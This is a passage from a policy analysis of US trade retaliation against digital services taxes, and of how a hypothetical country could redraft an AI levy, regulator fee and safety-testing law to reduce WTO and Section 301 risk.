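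No WTO panel has ruled on a DST, and the United States has answered these taxes with its own trade law instead of a WTO complaint. Cipollini calls this a paradox because, in his view, the United States has a good claim that DSTs discriminate in practice, but it has disabled the institution best placed to uphold that claim by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body since 2017. Any country that lost to the United States over a DST could now block the panel's ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear, as the United States has done in other disputes.

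The contradiction is real, but it explains less than Cipollini suggests. Joe Biden's administration kept blocking appointments, yet it had another forum for one DST complaint. In August 2024 it requested consultations with Canada under the USMCA, whose panel rulings cannot be appealed, though the dispute never went to a panel. A WTO victory would also have been worth little to Washington, which could expect more from tariffs, and sooner. A WTO case would have taken years, and if arbitrators valued the harm as they did for Antigua, the permitted retaliation could have been much smaller than the tax.

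Cipollini also warns that MPIA members could settle the law on DSTs among themselves, without the United States taking part. That seems unlikely, because governments whose companies rarely pay these taxes have little reason to sue over them.

### Section 301 and the first round, 2019–21

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable under the statute without breaking any treaty. USTR investigates, takes public comments and makes the finding itself. It can then impose tariffs, or fees and restrictions on the other country's services. The tariffs can apply to goods unrelated to the dispute.

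USTR's list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, has one entry on DSTs, covering 11 jurisdictions. USTR opened the case against France in July 2019 and the other ten in June 2020. It found that France's tax discriminated against American companies and departed from accepted tax principles, for example by taxing revenue instead of profit. A WTO panel could consider the discrimination, but no WTO rule requires a tax to follow accepted tax principles.

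In December 2019 USTR proposed duties of up to 100% on about $2.4 billion of French goods, including sparkling wine and cheese. By July 2020 it had settled on a 25% duty on $1.3 billion of cosmetics, soap and handbags, but delayed collection to allow for talks. In January 2021 it suspended the duties indefinitely and made similar findings against six more countries. It dropped the cases against Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU and Indonesia, which had not adopted the taxes.

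USTR announced duties on the six in June 2021 and suspended them the same day for 180 days. The last column below assumes that Americans would have gone on buying the same amount:

| Country | Tax rate | Goods on USTR's list | A year's duty at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | $1.3bn | $325m |
| Britain | 2% | $887m | $222m |
| Italy | 3% | $386m | $97m |
| Spain | 3% | $324m | $81m |
| Turkey | 7.5% | $310m | $78m |
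| India | 2% | about $120m | $30m |
| Austria | 5% | $65m | $16m |

USTR sized the 2021 lists so that the duties would raise roughly what it expected American companies to pay in tax. This was its own choice, because the statute requires such a match when a country has broken a trade agreement, but not when USTR merely finds a practice unreasonable or discriminatory.

### The truce

In October 2021 Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain agreed with the United States that they would keep their digital services taxes until a global tax deal replaced them, and would credit companies for part of what they paid in the meantime. Turkey and India reached similar agreements in November. USTR withdrew its retaliatory duties, which it had never collected.

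The replacement was to be Pillar One, a plan negotiated at the OECD to let countries tax part of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from customers in those countries. Hebous and colleagues describe it as stalled. Even if enough countries ratified it, it would cover fewer than 100 corporate groups and less than 2% of global profits. The truce ran out in June 2024 with nothing to replace it.

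In a February 2025 memorandum, President Donald Trump told USTR to decide whether to reopen the cases against Austria, Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and whether to investigate others, including Canada, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee. The memorandum covered foreign fines, penalties and "other burdens" as well as taxes, so an AI safety law that fined American developers could fall within its terms even if it charged no levy.

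### Who gave way

Canada's retreat was the most abrupt. Its 3% tax applied retroactively to revenue from 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced it would rescind the tax. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it could not easily wait for a legal ruling.

Other countries also pulled back on digital taxes, according to Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy. India had already dropped its 2% levy on e-commerce, and it removed its 6% levy on digital advertising in April 2025. Pakistan suspended a 5% tax on foreign digital companies that July. French deputies voted in October 2025 to raise their country's rate, but the government reportedly held back after American threats. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about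 tax on Big Tech* quotes senior Republicans in Congress who said the increase would leave "little choice but to pursue aggressive retaliatory actions".

These cases count against Cipollini's view that unilateral pressure merely postpones the conflict. Canada and India gave up taxes that no court had ruled against. Pressure clearly worked on Canada, but timing alone doesn't prove that threats caused every withdrawal, and India in particular had its own reasons to want a trade deal.

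The United States has also used its reciprocal trade agreements to restrict DSTs. In October 2025 Malaysia and Cambodia promised not to impose DSTs that discriminate against American companies, and several Latin American governments made similar promises the next month. Malaysia also agreed not to make American social media platforms and cloud providers pay into a domestic fund. Such a promise would make it hard for a government to charge the same companies an AI levy for a cultural fund like the one Mensch proposes. Broad consumption taxes could also be disputed, since Global Trade Alert reports that the Malaysian and Cambodian deals contain commitments on indirect taxes.

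### After the Supreme Court ruling

For most of 2025, Trump could threaten tariffs at a few days' notice because he claimed the power to impose them under an emergency law. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in February 2026. Within hours, he signed an order for a 10% global tariff under another provision, Section 122, which limits such tariffs to 150 days (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026).

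USTR used those months to build cases under Section 301, which has no comparable limit on time or rates. On 11 March it opened investigations into manufacturing overcapacity in 16 economies, which Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) links directly to the tariffs the court had struck down. A day later it opened a set of cases on forced labour. JD Supra's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations Of 16 US Trade Partners* quotes USTR's list of subjects for later cases, which included DSTs and discrimination against American technology companies. *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026) reports that the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in April that he had digital cases "in draft" for use if negotiations failed.

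The forced labour cases show how quickly a USTR investigation can lead to tariffs. Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, report that the White House announced double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries on 23 July, just over four months after USTR opened the investigations. Country A could expect a similar warning period, longer than the few days Canada had but far shorter than a WTO case.

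### The threats of June and July 2026

On 26 June Trump wrote that any country imposing a DST on American companies would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods, whatever trade deal it had signed. The EU had ratified its own deal with the United States the day before (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). According to the Third World Network, a White House official later said that the tariff would be based on Section 301.

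Acting "immediately" seems to conflict with that statute, which requires USTR to investigate and hold consultations before it acts. USTR might try to rely on its earlier findings for countries such as France, but it has made none about a new Polish tax or about AI levies anywhere. An importer could also ask an American court whether a 100% duty on all of a country's goods is an appropriate response to a tax on a few companies. The importer would have a reasonable argument, since USTR chose a far smaller response in 2021, but importers might have to pay the duty for a long time before the court ruled.

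The July dispute was about fines. On the 23rd, the European Commission fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) for breaking the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. The next day, Trump announced that the United States would investigate the EU's treatment of American technology companies, and predicted "a substantial TARIFF". The idea was already circulating in Washington, where the technology policy think tank ITIF had published *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) in June. The paper set out what such an investigation might contain if talks with Brussels failed.

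An announcement on social media does not open a Section 301 case. USTR has to publish a notice that defines its scope, and TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) found none by 27 July. There is no clear sign of one since. The position in early December 2026 was roughly this:

| Subject | What the United States had done |
|---|---|
| DSTs in 11 jurisdictions | Set duties for seven countries in 2020–21, then withdrew them uncollected |
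| 100% tariff over DSTs | Threatened it in June 2026 |
| EU fines on technology companies | Announced an investigation in July 2026, with no formal opening evident |
| Brazil's digital trade and payment rules, among other subjects | Opened a case in July 2025, found some practices actionable in June 2026 and took action |
| Forced labour | Announced tariffs on more than 60 countries in July 2026 |
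| Manufacturing overcapacity | Made findings against 14 economies in November 2026 and proposed tariffs |

USTR's Brazilian case covered many subjects, from ethanol to deforestation (Textiles and Trade, *Notice of Determination in Brazil 301 Investigation*, 2026), so the resulting action is poor evidence of how the US would respond to a digital rule alone. The overcapacity findings are not about digital taxes, but they give Washington more leverage. The proposal includes a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). A government negotiating over those tariffs may also have to discuss its digital taxes.

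US retaliation could also go beyond tariffs. In December 2025 USTR named European service companies that might face fees or restrictions in the United States. The list included Accenture and Siemens, which Bloomberg News highlighted, and Mistral, which called for a levy on AI companies in Europe a few months later.

### The European reply

Interia Biznes' *UE zareagowała na groźby USA* (2026) reports the European Commission's response that member states are entitled to tax digital services and that the existing taxes do not discriminate against foreign companies. European governments argue that their rules apply to every company above a given size, wherever it comes from. Most of the taxes are written that way, but this does not refute the claim that they discriminate in practice.

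Several governments have acted on that view. Britain kept its 2% tax when it agreed a trade deal with the US in May 2025. France, Italy and Spain still charge 3%, and Austria charges 5% on digital advertising. Belgium may follow with a 3% tax in 2027, according to Econofact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*. Poland plans a 3% tax on companies with worldwide revenue above €1 billion, and TaxProf Blog's *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games* (2026) adds that the European Commission is again considering an EU-wide tax to help fund the EU budget. An earlier version failed because it needed every member state's consent.

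*Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego* (Trela, 2026) reports that Poland's digital affairs minister said within a week of the June threat that work on the bill would continue. Poland can be bolder than Country A because it belongs to the EU, a customs union of 27 countries with a common trade policy. Since 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has also allowed it to answer economic pressure with its own restrictions. Turkey had no such backing, and Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026) lists it with Canada among the countries that yielded.

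### What Country A stands to lose

Suppose that every foreign company paying Country A's levy is American. Together they pay $96 million a year. If USTR used its 2021 method, it would look for goods on which a 25% duty raises the same amount:

$96 million ÷ 0.25 = $384 million

That is almost exactly the size of the Italian list. This calculation assumes that Americans keep buying as much as before. If the duty cut their purchases by 40%, USTR would need to list $640 million of goods to collect the full $96 million, and Country A's exporters would lose $256 million of sales.

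For the June threat, suppose that Country A sells $20 billion of goods a year to the United States and that a 100% duty would cut this by 80%:

| US response | Goods covered | Duty collected | Sales lost by Country A's exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% duty, purchases unchanged | $384m | $96m | None |
| 25% duty, purchases fall by 40% | $640m | $96m | $256m |
| 100% duty on everything, purchases fall by 80% | $20bn | $4bn | $16bn |

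Lost sales overstate the damage, because exporters can find other customers for some of their goods and workers can find other jobs. If Country A lost 20 cents of income for each dollar of lost sales, the duty in the second row would cost it about $51 million a year. The levy raises $98 million, so the treasury could compensate the exporters and have money left over. The 100% duty would cost $3.2 billion, so a chance of about 3% in a given year would be enough to cancel out the levy's revenue.

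Nobody can estimate such a small probability with much confidence. USTR withdrew the duties of 2020–21 before collecting anything, and a 100% duty would also hurt the American companies that buy from Country A. But Canada considered the danger serious enough to drop its tax within two days. Country A's finance ministry should at least identify which of its industries depend on American buyers, since their owners will be the first to contact it when the US threatens duties.

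Winning a WTO case against US retaliatory duties would not protect the industries they target. A duty aimed at one country's goods would normally break US commitments on maximum tariffs and most-favoured-nation treatment. The panel in *US – Tariff Measures* ruled against Section 301 duties on Chinese goods in 2020, but the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, so the ruling did not become binding. Country A could expect the same result if it challenged US duties.

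Making the levy more lawful could enlarge the US retaliation list. If Country A removed the thresholds and charged every supplier 2%, most of the discrimination claim would disappear. But American companies would pay $100 million instead of $96 million, and the matching list would grow from $384 million of goods to $400 million. USTR might find it harder to call a flat levy discriminatory, but it could still call a tax on revenue unreasonable.

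Conversely, Country A could keep a plainly discriminatory levy for years and face little retaliation, even after losing at the WTO, if the companies paying it came from a country as small as Antigua.

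## Redrafting the measure to lower the risk

Country A can fix most of the legal weaknesses in its bill and still have an AI regulator, enforceable duties towards patients and safety tests before sale. The main loss would be the levy's $68 million surplus, which has no safety purpose that a panel would accept. The government would also lose some control, because foreign laboratories would run some of the tests and most hospital AI would stay on foreign servers.

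### Choosing what to charge for

Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a government should decide what a tax is for before it chooses the base or the rate. They think fees on the regulated companies are a good way to fund oversight, while a tax meant to change behaviour should fall on something the company can reduce. Country A's levy raises three times what the regulator needs, and a developer cannot lower its bill by making its model safer.

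The table compares the levy with three alternatives. In this example, Country A collects a 10% value-added tax (VAT) from domestic AI suppliers but not from foreign ones.

| Design | Yearly yield | Foreign and domestic burden | Trade risk | What Country A gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% revenue tax with thresholds | $98m | 1.92% and 0.40% | High | Nothing |
| Cost-recovery fee on all AI revenue | $30m | 0.55% for both | Low | $68m a year |
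| 2% on revenue from models above 10^26 operations | $91m | 1.80% and 0.20% | High, with a better safety defence | Any charge on dangerous smaller models |
| VAT extended to imported AI | Up to $200m | 10% for both, which many business customers reclaim | Lowest | Any incentive to reduce risk |

The fee spreads the regulator's $30 million budget over all $5.5 billion of AI sales in the country. Foreign suppliers would pay $27.3 million instead of $96 million, and domestic suppliers $2.7 million instead of $2 million. The domestic total would rise by only $0.7 million, but companies that now pay nothing would owe about $2.2 million of the new total, and they will complain to their members of parliament.

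Country A could spare the smallest companies without bringing back the discrimination by exempting the first $1 million of every supplier's local AI revenue, regardless of the supplier's size. If 60 foreign and 40 domestic suppliers each used the whole allowance, the rate would rise to about 0.56%, and the average burden would be 0.55% for foreign suppliers and 0.51% for domestic ones. Under the original thresholds, the foreign burden is 4.8 times the domestic one.

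A fee on revenue still has faults. At a 5% profit margin, the 0.55% fee takes about 11% of a supplier's profit, compared with 40% for the 2% levy. It can also apply twice to the same work. If a hospital pays a software company $100, and the company pays $40 of that to a model developer, the fee applies to $140 of revenue. *Taxing the Matchmakers* (Cole, 2026) illustrates this problem at a higher rate with a stylised travel example, in which a 3% DST takes about 39% of the combined income of the companies involved. Country A could let suppliers deduct what they pay to other fee payers, but at 0.55% the extra paperwork may not be worth it.

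The law itself should contain the fee formula, as the ruling on the EU's platform fees showed. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* refers to "pro rata shares" without specifying what they are proportional to. Country A should also carry any surplus into the next year's calculation, so that the fee cannot slowly turn into a tax.

### Charging by the model, the token or the computation

A flat charge per model would take a larger share of revenue from developers that earn less in Country A, although it looks fair because each model needs a test. Dividing the $30 million among twelve models gives a charge of $2.5 million per model. That is 1.7% of revenue for the developer that earns $150 million in Country A and 12.5% for one that earns $20 million, which might leave the market. All twelve models are foreign, so a challenger could easily show that the charge falls entirely on foreign models.

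Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare taxing computation with taxing tokens. They point out that if a developer halves the computing needed for the same answer, a tax on computation halves too, although the answer is worth just as much. They prefer a percentage of what customers pay for tokens, which a country can collect where people use the model. But they would exempt companies below a revenue threshold, and a badly chosen threshold would recreate Country A's original problem.

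A fixed amount per token would be worse. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats an estimate that token prices have fallen by a factor of roughly 200 a year. At that pace, a charge equal to 2% of today's price would be four times the price in a year. Suppliers can also change what counts as a token.

### What VAT can and cannot do

VAT is the safest way to raise general revenue because it applies at one rate to everything in its base, whoever sells it. Foreign suppliers do not need a local office to pay it. Hebous and colleagues report that more than 60 countries make foreign sellers register and collect VAT on digital services or low-value goods, usually for sales to consumers. When the customer is a business, it can account for the tax itself. The United States would find it awkward to object to this method because a 2018 Supreme Court ruling allows its own states to collect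 sales tax from sellers with no physical presence in the state.

If $2 billion of Country A's AI imports go to buyers who cannot reclaim VAT, such as households, banks and hospitals, a 10% VAT would raise $200 million. About $40 million of this would come from the government's own ministries and so would not be new money, but the rest would still exceed the old levy. The EU's experience also suggests that the sums can be large, since its VAT schemes for online sales brought in more than €33 billion in 2024, although those schemes also cover goods (Enache, *Are Digital Services Taxes a Viable Solution for the EU Budget?*). In Tse (2026), *GST over a digital services tax for AI*, Matt Nolan of Australia's e61 Institute likewise argues that, for AI, the country should raise its existing consumption tax before inventing a new one.

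The objection is that VAT does nothing to reduce danger. A supplier charges the same rate on a carefully tested model and a recklessly developed one, and a manufacturer that reclaims the tax has no reason to care about it. VAT also doesn't directly fund a regulator. The revenue goes to the treasury, and parliament can cut the regulator's budget in any year unless it earmarks some of that revenue. Faivre and Cen think steady funding matters because annual budgets shift with political priorities.

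Both points are correct, but neither justifies keeping the 2% levy, which does not discourage risk either. Country A can raise revenue through VAT, fund the regulator with the fee and use the safety test to address dangerous models.

### Who ends up paying

French ministers said their digital services tax would fall on the technology giants. The finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, promised that "no individual and no service user will be affected", as quoted in the Disruptive Competition Project's *French consumers and firms will pay most of French digital tax*. But one forecast was that the targeted companies would bear only about 5% of the tax. Bloomberg Tax's *French Digital Tax Will Be Borne by Consumers, Tax Advisers Say* (2019) attributes the forecast to a Deloitte Taj study commissioned before the tax began by CCIA, the trade association of the technology companies, which had an interest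 in the result.

Amazon's prices offer better evidence because researchers could observe them after governments had introduced the taxes. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) finds that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the DST, and that sellers largely passed the increase on to consumers. A 2025 version of the paper (Muddasani and Langenmayr, 2025) put the average rise at about half the tax, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In *Update to digital services fee starting March 20*, Amazon openly told British sellers that they would pay a 3% surcharge on their fees for sales in its French, Italian and Spanish stores, or 45 cents on a €15 commission.

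Sellers do not always pass costs on in full. Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied two ordinary increases in Amazon's fees and found that sellers passed only about 45% of their added cost on to consumers. The increases covered only some products, so sellers may have worried about losing customers to products whose fees had not changed.

Hebous and colleagues based their finding that DSTs reduce digital imports on trade data for 2005 to 2023. They compared how imports of digital services and other services changed after a country adopted a DST, then compared that difference with the one in countries without a DST. The relative fall in digital imports was statistically significant. The method accounts for worldwide changes in demand for each kind of service and for changes in a country's overall services trade with each partner. It would not account for something else that affected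 only digital imports when the tax began, such as a new privacy law.

Their digital category also does not fully match the tax. It covers telecommunications, computer and information services, but statisticians usually record online advertising, a main target of DSTs, under other business services. Hebous and colleagues also accept that the fall in imports does not clearly show who bears the tax.

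Country A's own hospitals and banks will therefore probably pay much of any charge on AI. Suppliers may pass on a larger share of the uniform fee than of the old levy, because a hospital could no longer avoid it by switching to an exempt company. But even if the foreign developer passed on the whole fee, the hospitals it supplies would pay about $820,000 more a year, compared with $3 million under the levy.

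Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that a digital services tax may still make large digital companies less competitive against physical shops. Some ministers would welcome that result, but a challenger would use it as evidence that the tax changes the conditions of competition.

### Replacing location with access

Country A wants local servers and subsidiaries for several reasons, and each has a substitute that lets a developer keep serving private hospitals and banks from abroad:

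| What Country A wants | Duty that could replace the local requirement | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the system | Remote access to logs and records within 24 hours of a request | Surprise visits to the server room |
| Privacy for patients | Removal of names, encryption and a yearly independent security audit | Full protection from foreign court orders |
| Someone to hold responsible | A local legal contact, named officers and a bond to cover fines | Local assets beyond the bond |
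| Service during a crisis | A tested plan for moving to another supplier | Physical control of the machines |

The rule on contacts can be light. New York's law requires a large developer to name a main contact and two substitutes to answer government inquiries, and the regulator can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file. In Country A, the stronger penalty would be to suspend the supplier's right to sell to hospitals. The bond is useful because suspension would not help with a supplier that had already decided to leave. The bond should rise with local sales, since a large fixed sum would keep out small foreign suppliers much as a compulsory subsidiary would.

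Remote audits have limits. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to keep independent usage records that tax authorities can compare with a developer's reports, and would inspect the model's internal workings only as a last resort. They concede that nobody can yet check token counts reliably from outside, and that the cloud records would miss companies running models on their own machines. A health regulator has an easier task in one respect, because the hospital keeps its own record of what it sent. But that record would not show whether the developer kept an extra copy, so Country A would still need to audit the foreign system.

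As a narrow fallback, the bill could let the regulator require local processing for a particular kind of record, such as complete genomes, if it finds in writing that no audit or technical safeguard can protect that record. The regulator would review the decision every two years. Country A can also keep strict hosting rules for the armed forces and for AI that ministries buy for their own use. Those purchases are largely outside the relevant GATS duties, and they include the systems where a foreign court order or a cut cable would do the most damage.

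### Making the safety test easier to defend

The law should list the dangerous abilities the test covers, the scoring method and the pass mark. It should not publish the questions, because developers could train their models to answer them. Country A could no longer fail a model on suspicion alone, but it could keep an emergency power to suspend a model for up to, say, 30 days while it gathers evidence.

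Accepting foreign laboratories would end the two-year queue, but developers who choose and pay their own laboratories have a reason to look for a lenient one. Country A could prevent this by assigning each model to a laboratory from its accredited list and paying for the test out of the fee. If the twelve tests cost $500,000 each on top of the regulator's budget, the total would rise to $36 million and the fee to about 0.65%. That seems a reasonable price for cutting the wait to about five months.

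The same approach works for paperwork. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's regulator may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that follows the designated rules also complies with New York's reporting rule, provided it sends the state a copy of each report. Country A could recognise foreign rules in the same way, but it should let every government apply for recognition on the same criteria to avoid a most-favoured-nation claim.

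The test should follow an international standard if a suitable one exists; otherwise, the government should explain how it chose its own. New York already requires large developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards, as DWT notes. Country A could accept such a framework as part of a developer's application while keeping its own pass mark. The screening test for smaller models, including domestic ones, would take local companies some time and money, but it would improve both safety and the legal defence.

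Country A should send the draft to other governments while it can still change the text. For robots and other goods, the TBT Agreement often requires this, and the usual comment period is 60 days. If the danger is urgent, the agreement lets a government act first and notify afterwards. For chatbots, the GATS requires notice of new laws that significantly affect trade in scheduled services, but not of drafts, so early notice would be voluntary. Foreign companies will use the time to lobby, and in doing so they will reveal most of the arguments their governments would later take to a panel, when changing the law would be harder.

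### The drafting file

Officials should keep a file of dated papers for the government's lawyers to use if another country brings a case.

- **The aim.** One statement, in the same words as the bill, for each measure. The fee pays for the regulator, and the test keeps dangerous models off the market.
- **Evidence of risk.** Test results for models on both sides of the compute threshold, with the views of experts who disagree and the reasons for not following them.
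- **Alternatives.** The cost and likely effect of each option. For hospital data, the file would compare $2 million for encryption and audits with $13 million for local servers and a subsidiary.
- **Enforcement.** Waiting times, refusals and fines for foreign and domestic suppliers, with the number of suppliers in each group.

The file has to guide the decision, because papers that officials write afterwards to justify a bill tend to look like after-the-fact justifications. If the file shows that a cheaper alternative would protect patients equally well and ministers reject it anyway, a challenger could use that finding against the measure, and the remedy is to change the bill.

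### Mistakes in existing laws

French officials gave the United States a lot of material for its case against the tax. USTR's *Section 301 Investigation*, its 2019 report on the tax, counts 75 tweets in which Le Maire used "GAFA", the tag for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, before the government unveiled its proposal. The government called the measure the "GAFA tax" on one of its websites. One deputy told a parliamentary committee that the tax would give French start-ups "a comparative advantage". When Amazon announced that it would pass on the cost, an aide to Le Maire said this would make Amazon less competitive, "and so much the better".

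USTR was making a case against France, and a WTO panel would not accept all of its reasoning. Still, the problem would have remained even if ministers had said less, because USTR found similar fault with the text of the tax. It expected eight of the nine groups paying the advertising part to be American, while the tax did not cover traditional advertising, where French companies are strong.

Other mistakes are easier to overlook:

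| Mistake | Example | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating local revenue from a worldwide average | France multiplies worldwide revenue by the share of users or transactions in France | Charge actual revenue from local customers |
| Backdating | France passed its tax in July 2019 and applied it from January | Start after the law is published |
| Letting companies offset local corporate tax | Poland's draft DST, as Enache describes it | Give no credit that only companies taxed locally can use |
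| Favouring local institutions | New York exempts research at universities in the state | Exempt the same research wherever it takes place |

The French formula can greatly misstate a platform's revenue from France. Suppose a platform earns $100 million from ten million transactions, 750,000 of which involve users in France. The formula attributes $7.5 million to France. If those transactions bring in only $8 each, the true figure is $6 million, and the platform pays 25% too much tax.

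### A checklist before the bill reaches parliament

1. Does each measure have one stated aim, and do ministers describe it in the same way as the bill?
2. Has someone checked the schedule of commitments and every regional trade agreement for each service the bill affects?
3. Does the charge raise only what its stated purpose needs, using a formula in the law?
4. What percentage of their own revenue do foreign and domestic suppliers pay, on average?
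5. Could a supplier comply from abroad? If not, which specific danger requires it to move?
6. Do strict hosting rules apply only to defence and the government's own purchases, apart from exceptions with written reasons?
7. Can a developer read the test criteria and pass mark before it applies?
8. Can laboratories and regulators from any country qualify on the same terms?
9. Do domestic products that pose the same danger face the same rule?
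10. Have other governments seen the draft, and has the government answered their comments?
11. Has the finance ministry estimated what American tariffs would cost?

### What redrafting cannot fix

A bill that passes the first ten checks can still fail the last one. If all the foreign payers were American, they would pay $27.3 million in fees. USTR's 2021 method would then produce a list of about $109 million of Country A's goods, compared with $384 million under the original levy. That is an improvement, but an American president might still treat a regulator's fee like a digital services tax.

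A smaller charge also raises less money to offset the risk of extreme retaliation. On the earlier assumptions, a yearly chance of about 3% of a 100% US duty was enough to cancel out the levy's revenue. For a $30 million fee, a chance of just under 1% is enough. The redraft should make such a duty less likely, but nobody can say whether it lowers the chance by enough.

Irwin and colleagues recommend that governments adopt AI taxes in regional coalitions, which a large power would find harder to pressure than a single country. Country A could instead drop the AI levy and fund the regulator from general VAT receipts. Suppliers would then have no levy to complain about, but the regulator would have to ask parliament for its $30 million every year.
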